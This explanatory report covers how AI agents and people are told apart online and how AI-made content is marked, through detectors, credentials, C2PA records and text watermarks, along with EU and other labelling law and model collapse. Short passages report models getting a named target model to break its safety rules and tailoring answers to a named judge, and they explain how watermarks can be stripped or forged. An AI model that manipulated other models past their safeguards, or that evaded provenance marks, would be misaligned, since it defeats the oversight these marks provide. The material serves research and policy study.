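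*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested models without such training. Each model was given 557 pairs of chats from an earlier experiment, in which a person had questioned one human and one AI, and was asked which chat was with the human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%, compared with 54.6% for the people who had asked the questions. Several smaller models did no better than chance. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was the most accurate, at 89.4%.

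These averages hide a large weakness. When the AI in the chat was told to play a shy, nerdy student, Claude's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0% and GPT-5.5's from 93.4% to 57.6%. GPTZero still did well on the student persona but did poorly on Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot that both language models recognised every time. GPTZero seems to detect statistical patterns in text from modern language models, while Claude and GPT-5.5 seem to respond more to what the speaker says.

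Outside the experiment, an agent would also have only one conversation to judge, not a pair with exactly one human in it. On single chats, GPTZero's accuracy dropped to 77.4%. The best judges were also newer than the AIs in the chats, and their training data may have included text from those AIs. Hager and colleagues say future work should test whether newer models can recognise others released around the same time.

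In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected people's short written answers to questions about stories involving irony or deception, and paired each with an answer from GPT-4 or GPT-5. More than 3,800 people, as well as the models, then tried to tell the human and AI answers apart. The researchers measured skill as d′, which is 0 for guessing, rises with accuracy and is negative when a judge is systematically wrong.

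| Who judged | Whose answers | d′ when asked to find the AI | d′ when asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 and humans | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 and humans | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 and humans | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 and humans | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 contradicted itself by treating the longer answer as the AI's when looking for the AI, and as the human's when looking for the human. GPT-5 didn't do this and easily beat the people, but it was judging its own writing, so the result may not carry over to another company's model. The difference between human and AI text also seems to be shrinking. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-4's answers from human ones with 98.3% accuracy, and GPT-5's with 92.5%.

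The available evidence suggests that speech is harder for machines to judge. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine AI models that judged recorded dialogues averaged 45.3%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.8%. Human judges scored 72.8%. Some models called nearly everything human. These models are now old, but the result gives little reason to expect that the restaurant's AI receptionist would recognise that it was talking to an AI booking agent.

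### Recognising which AI it is

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one language model can recognise another, an ability they call interlocutor awareness. A target model answered a prompt involving maths, programming, article summaries, general conversation, elections or moral dilemmas. A second model, the identifier, then read that single answer and chose the target's family from a list. The models came from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral.

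The identifiers did best on their own family, and many recognised it more than 90% of the time. Some of this may be because they tend to answer with their own family's name. On the maths problems, GPT models scored an F1 of only 0.37 for recognising GPT. If the five families appeared equally often, a model that answered "GPT" every time would score 0.33.

Other families were much harder to recognise, though GPT was a partial exception, probably because so much of its text has ended up in other models' training data. Models built for step-by-step reasoning scored 2 to 6.5 percentage points higher in F1 on families other than their own. Other models recognised GPT mostly by its style and reasoning, while stated preferences mattered more for recognising Claude.

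The identifier was right 33.8% of the time when the target model had come out before the identifier's training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it came out later. Guessing at random among the five model families would be right 20% of the time. A model therefore has the most trouble identifying the newest models, which it is increasingly likely to meet.

Choi and colleagues also looked at how models behave when they learn their partner's name. Models that explained maths problems to a named partner often helped it more, with gains of up to 10% for weaker partners. But models also tailored their answers to the known preferences of a named judge, and some became better at getting a named target to break its safety rules.

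None of this tests whether a model can tell an AI from a human, since every answer came from an AI and "human" was not one of the families. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. *CAPTA* (2026) does far better at the same kind of task by asking specially chosen questions instead of reading one answer to an unrelated question. A website puts the questions into a CAPTCHA-like challenge and infers from the answers which model runs the agent. With ten questions, the method averaged 99.0% accuracy across 25 well-known models, but it still only chooses among known AIs.

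### Tests that only an AI should pass

A site that wants AI visitors can reverse the usual CAPTCHA and set a task that is easy for an AI and hard for a person. Browser Use, which makes an AI agent, tried this for sign-ups. Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot* describes maths problems with scrambled text and numbers spelled out in a random language, such as the invented Toki Pona. The company ended the experiment in August 2026 and now tells most users to create an access key and give it to their agent.

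A person can pass such a test by pasting the puzzle into a chatbot, so passing it shows access to an AI but not that an AI is signing up. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), a report by 10a Labs, people can solve the posting CAPTCHA on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by hand or with a language model and then post through an agent's account. The report also describes two spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

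*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to distinguish agents acting on their own from those prompted by people, using their posting times afterwards. An agent on a schedule posts at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post immediately interrupts that pattern. This is a reasonable clue, but a person's script can also post at regular intervals, and an agent that reacts to the news will post irregularly without human prompting.

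According to *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a ten-line script with no AI can solve common reverse CAPTCHAs, which ask for things like decoding a string or listing prime numbers. The paper proposes a test with three rounds instead. In each, the visitor has 15 seconds to read several hundred words of dense technical prose and answer a question using information scattered through the text. Later rounds depend on earlier answers, so the visitor must also remember them.

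The coding agent Claude Code took a median of 7.1 seconds per round and kept within the time limit in 18 of 20 sessions. It did less well on the questions, and some sessions ended early because of wrong answers. The 20 sessions therefore produced only 47 of a possible 60 rounds, and at most 13 sessions reached the third round. Xu and colleagues calculated from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds per round, but they didn't test any humans.

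That margin is wide enough to rule out an unaided human, even if the calculation is some way off. But a person who runs an agent can have it take the test and then write the posts themselves. To prevent this, a network would have to repeat the test with every post, and even then the agent might only be passing on its owner's words. The test is good enough for a network that wants its members to be able to run an AI, but it doesn't show an agent that the views it is reading come from another agent.

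### Proving that one is a person

The opposite approach is to ask humans to prove they are human. Tests given during a visit are now weak evidence of this. In 2025, ChatGPT's agent completed Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" check, according to a CAPTCHA timeline from Rutgers University. With a personhood credential, the check happens before the visit and in a more reliable setting. An issuer establishes that somebody is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example with the Orb, an iris scanner from Sam Altman's company Tools for Humanity. The person then receives a digital credential and can later show a site that they hold one, ideally without revealing who they are.

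A site can't easily tell whether a visitor without a credential is a person or an AI. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 visitors are people, 100 are AI agents, and 60% of the people and none of the agents have a credential. Of the 460 visitors without one, 360 are human, so a site that treated them all as machines would misclassify 78% of them. If 95% of people had a credential, only 45 humans would be without one, and the error rate would fall to 31%. As more people enrol, the rule becomes more accurate and sites become more likely to adopt it, which leaves the remaining people worse off. These people may be unable to reach an issuer or may not want their eyes scanned.

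Cloudflare, which favours anonymous credentials for other purposes, acknowledges this danger. A system that can prove one attribute can prove others, which sites may start to require. If issuers gave credentials only to devices whose manufacturer vouches for them, people with older devices would lose access. Cloudflare proposes testing any new method by whether anyone, anywhere, can still build their own device and browser, use any operating system and get onto the web.

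A credential also doesn't show who is using it. Its holder can lend it to an agent, much as people already give agents their passwords. A shopping agent running in its user's browser might have access to the credential without anyone deciding to lend it. Site operators who took the credential to mean that no AI was present would then be more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Credentials are more useful for limiting how many accounts one person can run. If each person can get only one credential, somebody who wants a thousand fake accounts needs a thousand people to lend or sell theirs. That could protect a free trial or an online poll quite well, even if some people voted through agents. The credential is then evidence that a person is behind the account, though an agent may be doing the typing.

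### Whether the line still matters

Cloudflare argues that sites should stop relying on the distinction between bots and humans. It sees no meaningful difference between a person booking concert tickets and an assistant doing it for them, since both make a few requests from an ordinary connection and both have a claim to privacy. Cloudflare therefore wants clients to prove good behaviour without proving who or what they are. One such proof is a token showing that the client has already passed some check, and Cloudflare handles billions of these a day. It expects that, without better methods, more sites will require a login before showing anything, which would stop people from reading free articles anonymously.

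It is less clear that such a system can be built. Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The web today is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked client can come back under a new identity. Cloudflare insists on keeping the web decentralised but also wants anonymity and accountability, and it admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to achieve all three.

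The argument is convincing for load, fraud and scraping. A ticket seller can limit each customer to four tickets without knowing whether the buyer is a person or a program. The detectors described above would add little to that rule and would sometimes turn away a person who uses a screen reader.

The AI teammates in Yan and colleagues' experiment are a harder case. They sent a reasonable number of messages, stayed on topic and broke no rule that a server could enforce. But in some groups two of the three members were AIs, and the one human didn't know. Good behaviour doesn't help when people count each member's view as another person's opinion. The same is true in product reviews, public consultations and support groups, where it still matters a great deal whether a participant is human, and text alone gives people very little help in telling.

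## Marks on AI-made content: labels, metadata, watermarks and detectors

The AI teammates in Yan and colleagues' experiment left statistical traces in their messages, but the people talking to them couldn't use them. An AI company can make detection easier by marking text or images as its model produces them. Content marks range from a line in a web page that anyone can write or delete to a pattern in word choice that survives copying and pasting. They are most useful to machines that read, such as the training crawler at the personal blog. The crawler's operator may want to know whether a person wrote the posts.

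### Labels on a page

A server sends headers with each page, just as a client sends them with each request. Abaris (2025), in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, proposed one called AI-Disclosure, in which a site states how far an AI was involved in making the page. For an article that an AI wrote and an editor then checked, the header might look like this:

```
AI-Disclosure: mode=ai-originated; provider="Example AI"; reviewed-by="news desk"
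```

The header covers everything in the server's response, so it can't separate a journalist's article from an AI-written sidebar on the same page. In a message to a web standards mailing list, Weekly (2026) proposed an HTML attribute that can, because a site adds it to one part of the page at a time:

```
<article ai-disclosure="none"> ... </article>
<aside ai-disclosure="ai-generated"> ... </aside>
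```

Weekly aligned the attribute's four values with those of the header:

| Header | HTML attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | `none` | No AI in the writing or in any substantial editing |
| `ai-modified` | `ai-assisted` | A person wrote it and an AI helped to edit it |
| `ai-originated` | `ai-generated` | An AI wrote it, and a person then reviewed or guided it |
| `machine-generated` | `autonomous` | An AI wrote it with little or no human review |

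Neither proposal is a standard. The header's first draft expired in November 2025, and Abaris posted a second on 30 January 2026 as an individual, without the backing of an IETF working group. Such drafts expire after six months, so this one expired in the summer unless Abaris renewed it. Weekly has asked the developers of Firefox and Safari for their positions on the attribute.

Both labels are declared signals. Abaris warns that anyone can fake the header, that clients must not base security decisions on it, and that they can infer nothing from its absence. A page labelled `machine-generated` probably is, because few site owners gain from falsely applying that label. A label of `none` is much weaker evidence, because the owner of a site full of machine-written articles has as much reason to send it as someone who writes without AI. Both labels are lost when someone copies a paragraph into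 an email.

### Signed records in files

C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, adds a signed record to a file. Suppose a company's image generator makes a picture. Its software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It writes a record containing the hash and statements about the picture, for example that a generative AI made it. It then signs the record with the company's private key and stores it in the file, with a certificate in which another organisation confirms whose key it is.

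To check the file, a program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. If someone has moved the record to a photograph of a real harbour, the hashes differ and the check fails. Anyone can read a genuine record, but forging another company's record requires that company's private key.

The record is much easier to lose than to forge. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) says that uploads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots can all remove it. A program that re-saves a picture may not copy the record, and a screenshot is a new file with only the visible pixels. Records are even less reliable for text. A PDF can hold one, but it stays behind when someone copies out a paragraph, and a chatbot's reply isn't a file that could hold one.

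Even an intact record doesn't prove whether AI generated an image. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the record Claude attaches to image files indicates that the file "was made or processed with Claude", so a family photograph that Claude converted to another format can carry it. Some cameras also sign their pictures under the same standard, so using one to photograph an AI image on a screen would give the photograph a genuine camera record.

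Because metadata is easily lost, OpenAI also uses Google's SynthID system to hide a watermark in the pixels of its images. The watermark can survive a screenshot that removes the C2PA record, though it carries far less detail. OpenAI extended the watermarking to audio in July 2026. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as other SynthID partners.

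### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to be in the words themselves, because text has no pixels to adjust. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the scheme that started most of the current research. It relies on the way a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and usually has several acceptable candidates for the next. For simplicity, the steps below treat every token as a word.

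1. Before each word, the software combines a secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. A share γ of the vocabulary is green. The split changes from word to word.
2. The software raises the score of every green word a little, and the model then chooses as usual. It can still choose a red word when only that word will do.
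3. A detector with the same key later recreates the split for each word of a text and counts how many words are green.

Somebody who doesn't know the key hits the green list only by chance, so about γT words of a human text of T words should be green. If g is the actual number, the detector computes how far g lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

```
z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))
```

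A 200-word text with γ = 0.5 would contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If it contains 130, then z = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. A human text would score that high roughly once in 90,000 times. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives an example with a threshold of z = 4. A watermarked passage with 72 green tokens out of 100 scores 4.4, while an unmarked one with 51 out of 91 scores 1.15.

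When the share of green words is above what chance would produce, z rises with the length of the text. In the 200-word example, 65% of the words are green. A 40-word text with the same share has a z of only 1.9, which about one in 35 human texts would reach. At that share, a text needs 178 words for z to reach 4.

### What Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT use now

The 2023 scheme makes green words slightly more likely than they would be under the model's own probabilities, which can reduce quality somewhat. Newer schemes mostly avoid this by leaving those probabilities unchanged. A model normally uses a random number to choose between two good words, and these schemes derive that number from the key instead. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi in place of dice. The game feels the same, but someone who knows the digits can later tell that the moves came from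 pi.

SynthID-Text, Google's version, has been in Gemini since 2024. After writing "The weather today was cold and", Gemini draws eight candidates for the next word from its own probabilities, perhaps "grey" five times, "overcast" twice and "windy" once. The key and the preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for each word in each of three rounds. In each round, the candidates are paired and the one with the higher score advances, with ties broken at random, until one candidate is left. The detector recomputes the scores for the words in a text and averages them. An average clearly above one half suggests that the text is watermarked. When all eight candidates are the same word, as they would be after "2 + 2 =", the tournament can't affect the choice, so it adds no detectable signal.

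Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 and applies it to Claude's text worldwide. Claude and Gemini use different keys, so a detector for one can't find the other's text. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October. It addresses a side effect of fixed-key schemes, which make repeated answers to the same question more alike. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it uses a set budget to limit how much of the model's randomness the key replaces. This keeps the answers more varied but makes the signal fainter.

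Many Claude users objected that a watermark must damage the text, especially code. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models. In prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a different random seed did. In code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

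### Short, predictable and edited text

OpenAI's own tests give the clearest figures for a deployed text watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI set its detector to flag at most 1% of unmarked texts. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those twice as long. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words.

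At the same 1% setting, Nemecek and colleagues' detector for open-source SynthID-Text found only 39% of 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token passages. This doesn't prove that textGrain is better, because the two teams used different models and texts, and the companies may run stronger settings than the open-source defaults. In code, the detector did little better than guessing because the watermark rarely changed the choice of token, which also protected the code's quality.

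Editing damages a watermark much more than one might expect from the number of changed words. In OpenAI's tests, detection fell to 17% when 25% of the words changed. The 2023 scheme shows how this can happen. If an editor replaces 50 of the 200 words in the example, no two of them adjacent, each replacement also spoils the next word, because the detector uses the wrong preceding word to recreate its lists. About 50 of the 100 affected words are then green by chance, and the other 100 words still contribute 65 green ones. The total drops from 130 to about 115, and z drops from 4.2 to 2.1.

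Some experimental watermarking schemes withstand editing much better. Puccetti describes one that could detect a watermark in as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits had replaced half of them. The scheme follows a long key sequence rather than the preceding words, so changing one word doesn't disturb the watermark in the words around it. It still needs text where the model had several plausible words to choose from.

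Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of Claude's watermark but says that a complete rewrite removes it. Another AI can do that rewrite in seconds, so hiding Claude's involvement takes little skill. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool advertised as removing the watermark had more than 10,000 stars (bookmarks) on the software site GitHub, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

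The watermark indicates that an AI chose the words, but a person may still have written the original work. If a Finnish novelist has Claude translate a chapter into English, the whole translation is watermarked. If Claude only corrects the chapter's punctuation, it may make too few choices for the watermark to be detectable. A crawler that discards watermarked text as machine-written would therefore discard the novelist's translated chapter, along with the work of many people who use AI to write in a second language.

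### Human text that sets off the detector

A watermark's big advantage over other ways of recognising AI text is supposed to be a known rate of false alarms. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that the real rate is often higher than advertised. They tested nine watermarks for text and images with 1,000 keys each, at an advertised rate of 1%, and the highest rates they measured were above 40%.

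One cause is that the guarantee often holds only on average over all possible keys. Dao and colleagues give the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human text and the remaining 10% flag 10% of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, as advertised. But a company uses one key for everything, and if it draws a bad one, it wrongly flags 10% of human texts. textGrain's average stayed near 1%, but some of its keys did considerably worse.

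SynthID's detector has no formula for how human text should score, so its developers take a sample of human text and set the threshold so that 1% of the sample exceeds it. This works only if later texts resemble the sample. With a threshold that suited other text, the detector flagged too much human-written Python code for every key tested.

Dao and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds. If a company wants an overall error of 1%, it can accept a 0.5% risk of drawing a bad key and allow a good key to flag up to 0.5% of human texts. The detector should then flag a text only if a random key would produce such a high score less than once in 40,000 times (0.5% × 0.5%). At most 0.5% of keys can then have error rates above 0.5%, because any more would push the average across keys over the limit. The 200-word example, at one in 90,000, would still meet this threshold. The method works for textGrain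 and the 2023 scheme, but not for SynthID's detector, whose guarantee depends on the sample.

These results are a reason for caution about the deployed systems, but they don't measure those systems directly. OpenAI's detector isn't public, so Dao and colleagues rebuilt it from the technical report, and they inferred which version of SynthID's detector is in use. Google and Anthropic could also calibrate their detectors separately on code. But even at the advertised false-positive rate of 1%, a crawler that checked a billion human-written pages would wrongly discard ten million.

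### Forged marks and open models

Someone can also edit watermarked text so that a company's model appears to have written something it didn't. If the watermarked 200-word example were a paragraph of sound medical advice, a forger could change two words so that it recommends a dangerous dose. At most four words would lose their green bias, z would stay at about 4.2, and the detector would still attribute the paragraph to the company's model. Puccetti describes this as a trade-off. A watermark that survives editing will also survive malicious editing, while a signature that breaks at the first changed character is easy to remove. Using both doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can delete the signed record and then edit the watermarked text.

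Watermarking has a more basic problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SynthID-Text and the 2023 scheme work as the software picks each word, but whoever runs the model controls that software and may be able to leave out the watermark simply by not switching it on.

Developers can instead train the watermark into the model itself. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many smaller networks and use only a few for each token. The watermark is built into some of those networks and makes certain words more likely, whatever software runs the model. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, the detector identified 92.5% of marked texts from 300 tokens. The watermark reduced output quality more than SynthID-Text did. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another language model, rose by 12–16%, and scores on a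 coding test fell by an average of 1.8%.

A developer still has to choose to add such a watermark, and further training by a user might weaken it. Developers also can't add one to copies of open models that people have already downloaded. So a crawler will keep finding unmarked AI text even if every large company marks its own.

### Who can read a mark

Any program can read an AI-Disclosure header or check a C2PA record, but reading a text watermark requires the key. Researchers have proved that, for the strongest published schemes, telling marked from unmarked text without the key is computationally infeasible. An outside crawler that downloads a page of Claude's prose therefore can't use the watermark to tell that an AI wrote it.

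Publishing the key would let anyone detect Claude's mark, but also forge it or remove it by replacing the right words. The watermarks described here, unlike signatures, use the same key for marking and checking. The companies therefore keep their keys secret and let others send texts to a detector.

| Company | Text with a watermark | Who can check text | Who can check images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Organisations it approves, such as regulators, media and researchers | Anyone, for C2PA records |
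| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and API output if the customer switches it on | Researchers and expert organisations it approves | Anyone, for C2PA records and SynthID |
| Google | Gemini | Users from a waiting list, as of August 2025 | Not compared here |

OpenAI keeps its text detector off the public web because it misses some watermarks and raises false alarms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Another reason to restrict access is that someone with unlimited use of a detector could keep changing a text and rechecking it until the mark disappeared.

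Even a crawler with access to every detector would have to send each page to each company in turn, which takes time and reveals to competitors what it is collecting. Text watermarks are therefore a poor tool for an agent that has only a second to judge a page before acting on it.

Outsiders also can't verify most of what companies say about their watermarks. Anthropic says Claude's watermark carries no information about users. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by trying every key, and that no outside test could rule this out. They don't suggest that Anthropic does this. The one claim they could test, that Claude's text contains no hidden characters, was correct.

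### Detectors that need no mark

When text has no mark, or has one that a crawler can't read, the crawler can fall back on a statistical detector such as GPTZero or Pangram. Their developers train a classifier on large collections of human and AI text. It learns patterns in the writing of current models, such as frequent use of "quietly", which Anthropic mentions as a common sign of AI writing. The method doesn't require AI companies to cooperate, and it can also work on text from open-weight models.

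A detector's accuracy depends heavily on the text. GPTZero correctly classified only 77.4% of the single chats in Hager and colleagues' experiment. Chats are short and informal, so they give a detector less to work with than articles do. Dao and colleagues note that these detectors are very successful in many domains but have no guaranteed limit on false alarms. A detector with a low error rate on newspaper articles may still make many errors on product descriptions or essays by people writing in a second language. New models also write differently from the ones a detector was trained on, and Zhao and colleagues found GPT-5's answers harder to distinguish from human ones than GPT-4's.

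A crawler has an advantage over a teacher with a single essay because it can collect whole websites. Suppose a detector flags 5% of human articles and 80% of AI ones. One flagged article may well be human, but if the detector flags 780 of a site's 1,000 articles, chance errors can't plausibly explain the result. The detector may still be making the same mistake on every page, as SynthID's did with Python code, if the site covers a technical subject in a formulaic style.

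### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has turned marking from a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Under Article 50(2), companies that provide generative AI systems must mark the text, images, audio and video those systems produce, so that software can read the mark and detect that an AI made or altered the content. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing, such as grammar checkers, are exempt. Article 50(1) separately covers AI systems that talk to people.

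The law doesn't name a technique. The details are in the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, a voluntary code that independent experts completed on 10 June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have accepted the code as adequate, so a company that signs it can rely on it to show that it complies with the law. Other companies have to convince national authorities that their own measures are good enough.

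According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Code's layered approach requires a company to use at least two techniques when no single one meets all four requirements. These are typically a signed, time-stamped metadata record and a watermark. Logging all output, or storing fingerprints to compare later texts with, is optional.

Free-form text needs only one layer of marking because it can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs no watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters discussed the threshold with major AI companies (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

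The threshold is sensible because detectors do poorly on short passages, but it excludes much of what agents write. A product review from the shopping agent or a message between negotiating agents will often be under 150 words.

The Code also includes measures to make marks easier to read. Detectors should in principle be free, and regulators, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers must get free access without volume limits. It isn't clear how the current restrictions on ordinary users fit the general rule of free access. By 2 February 2027, companies that sign must make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a standard interface that passes a query to the right detector, a publicly readable hint in the content about which detector to use, a shared detector, or something equivalent. Of these options, the standard interface would help an outside crawler most, because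 the crawler could send one query instead of one to every company.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives older systems until 2 December. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that this extension came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

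### Who signed, and what they have done

According to the European Commission's list, 266 organisations had signed the Code by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the section for AI providers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list. Both must still comply with Article 50(2) if they offer their systems in the EU, but they can't use the Code to show that they do. xAI also runs a fetcher that passes for an ordinary browser.

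The December deadline passed only days ago, so the best evidence of compliance is the companies' own documentation. The most detailed is Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, which lists 19 models with text watermarks, including Claude Opus 3 and others that predate the law. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how random the model's word choices are. Developers change those settings for ordinary reasons, so some of Claude's text will be unmarked even when no one is trying to hide that AI wrote it.

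OpenAI's approach leaves larger gaps. In October it promised watermarks within weeks for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, but not elsewhere, so European readers can still find unmarked ChatGPT text on websites by US authors. API customers, who build their own products on OpenAI's models, have to switch the watermark on. OpenAI says this lets them decide how to meet their transparency obligations.

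A list of marked models doesn't show how much of the AI text on the web carries a detectable mark. Some of that text comes from older or open models, which may not add a mark, and people edit, translate or shorten other text, which can remove it. Outsiders can count the images that carry C2PA records, but to measure the share of AI text that is marked, they would need every company's detector and a way to recognise unmarked AI text. Nemecek and colleagues want independent audits, a common test procedure and matched samples of text with and without the watermark. Without these, a regulator can confirm that a company has a watermark but must rely on the company's own claims about how well it works.

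### China and California

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, almost a year before the EU's. They require visible labels on content that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to mark content but doesn't require platforms to check for the marks. Platforms can't find China's hidden label in a screenshot, because a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata.

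California's AI Transparency Act came into force on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's marking duty. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate, and to offer a free public detection tool. The Act does not cover text, so it gives companies no reason to watermark a chatbot's prose. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls the Act very similar to the EU's rules and nevertheless suggests that Claude's text watermark may also serve to comply with it.

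## What unmarked AI content does to training data

A crawler that collects text for an AI company will keep finding AI writing that has no mark it can read. Training on this text could make the next model's output less varied or teach it earlier models' mistakes. It could also pass on a trait or planted content that nobody at the company intended. Researchers have mostly studied the loss of variety, which they call model collapse.

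### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model learns to write recipes from 100 examples: 60 for pasta, 39 for soup and one for reindeer stew. It learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new recipes, and a second model learns from those alone. Each new recipe has a 1% chance of being reindeer stew, so the chance that none of them is equals 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that none of them is soup is practically zero.

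If the stew drops out, the second model isn't trained on it and can't bring it back. If it survives, the risk is similar in the next round, and after ten rounds the chance that it has disappeared is over 80%. Each round can remove kinds of recipe but can't add any, so in the very long run only one kind is left, with a 60% chance that it is pasta.

This argument comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the 2024 Nature paper by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues that made the idea widely known. Real models add further errors because a network may be unable to represent the true pattern or may fail to learn it. The paper describes an early stage of collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

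To test this, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. For every block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model then wrote the next 64. They trained the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and so on for nine generations. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles; lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

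The model's perplexity (lower is better) was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. Later models trained only on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. The damage was minor when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

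The experiment was harsher than real training in at least two ways. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual wording. In the main version, each model was trained only on its predecessor's text, whereas developers can keep using the human text they already have.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After each round of training, the newest model wrote a new collection of the same size. One version of the experiment replaced the previous data with this new collection, and another added it to everything collected so far. The table gives the results for the smallest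 model, where a lower loss means better predictions.

| Training data | Loss in round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's text | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Only the last model's text, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | Not reported |
| Original stories plus all generated text | 1.82 | 1.74 | Not reported |

The middle row shows that more data alone does not explain the bottom row's better result. Larger models showed the same pattern.

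Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If c is the first model's error, the expected error after n rounds is:

```
Replacing:  c · n
Adding:     c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)
```

When data accumulates, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the total at that point. Its random noise therefore moves the model only 1/i as far as it would with replacement, and adds c/i² to the squared error instead of c. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and about 1.55c with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65c.

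The language experiment used no human text, which is a weakness in a study of human and AI data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original TinyStories, so the experiment only compares keeping the first data with discarding it. In a separate test with photographs of faces, accumulating data preserved the main kinds of variation, but glasses and accessories appeared less often in the generated faces, so a good average can evidently hide the loss of uncommon details.

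The study also counts collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves, again in a simplified regression setting, that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The two results are compatible because an error can stay below a limit without falling. If this happened in practice, a company could spend heavily on collecting more data without getting a better model.

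*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, under which a model has collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the fall in loss from 1.82 to 1.74 doesn't show whether collapse occurred, because three more collections of original stories might have lowered the loss further.

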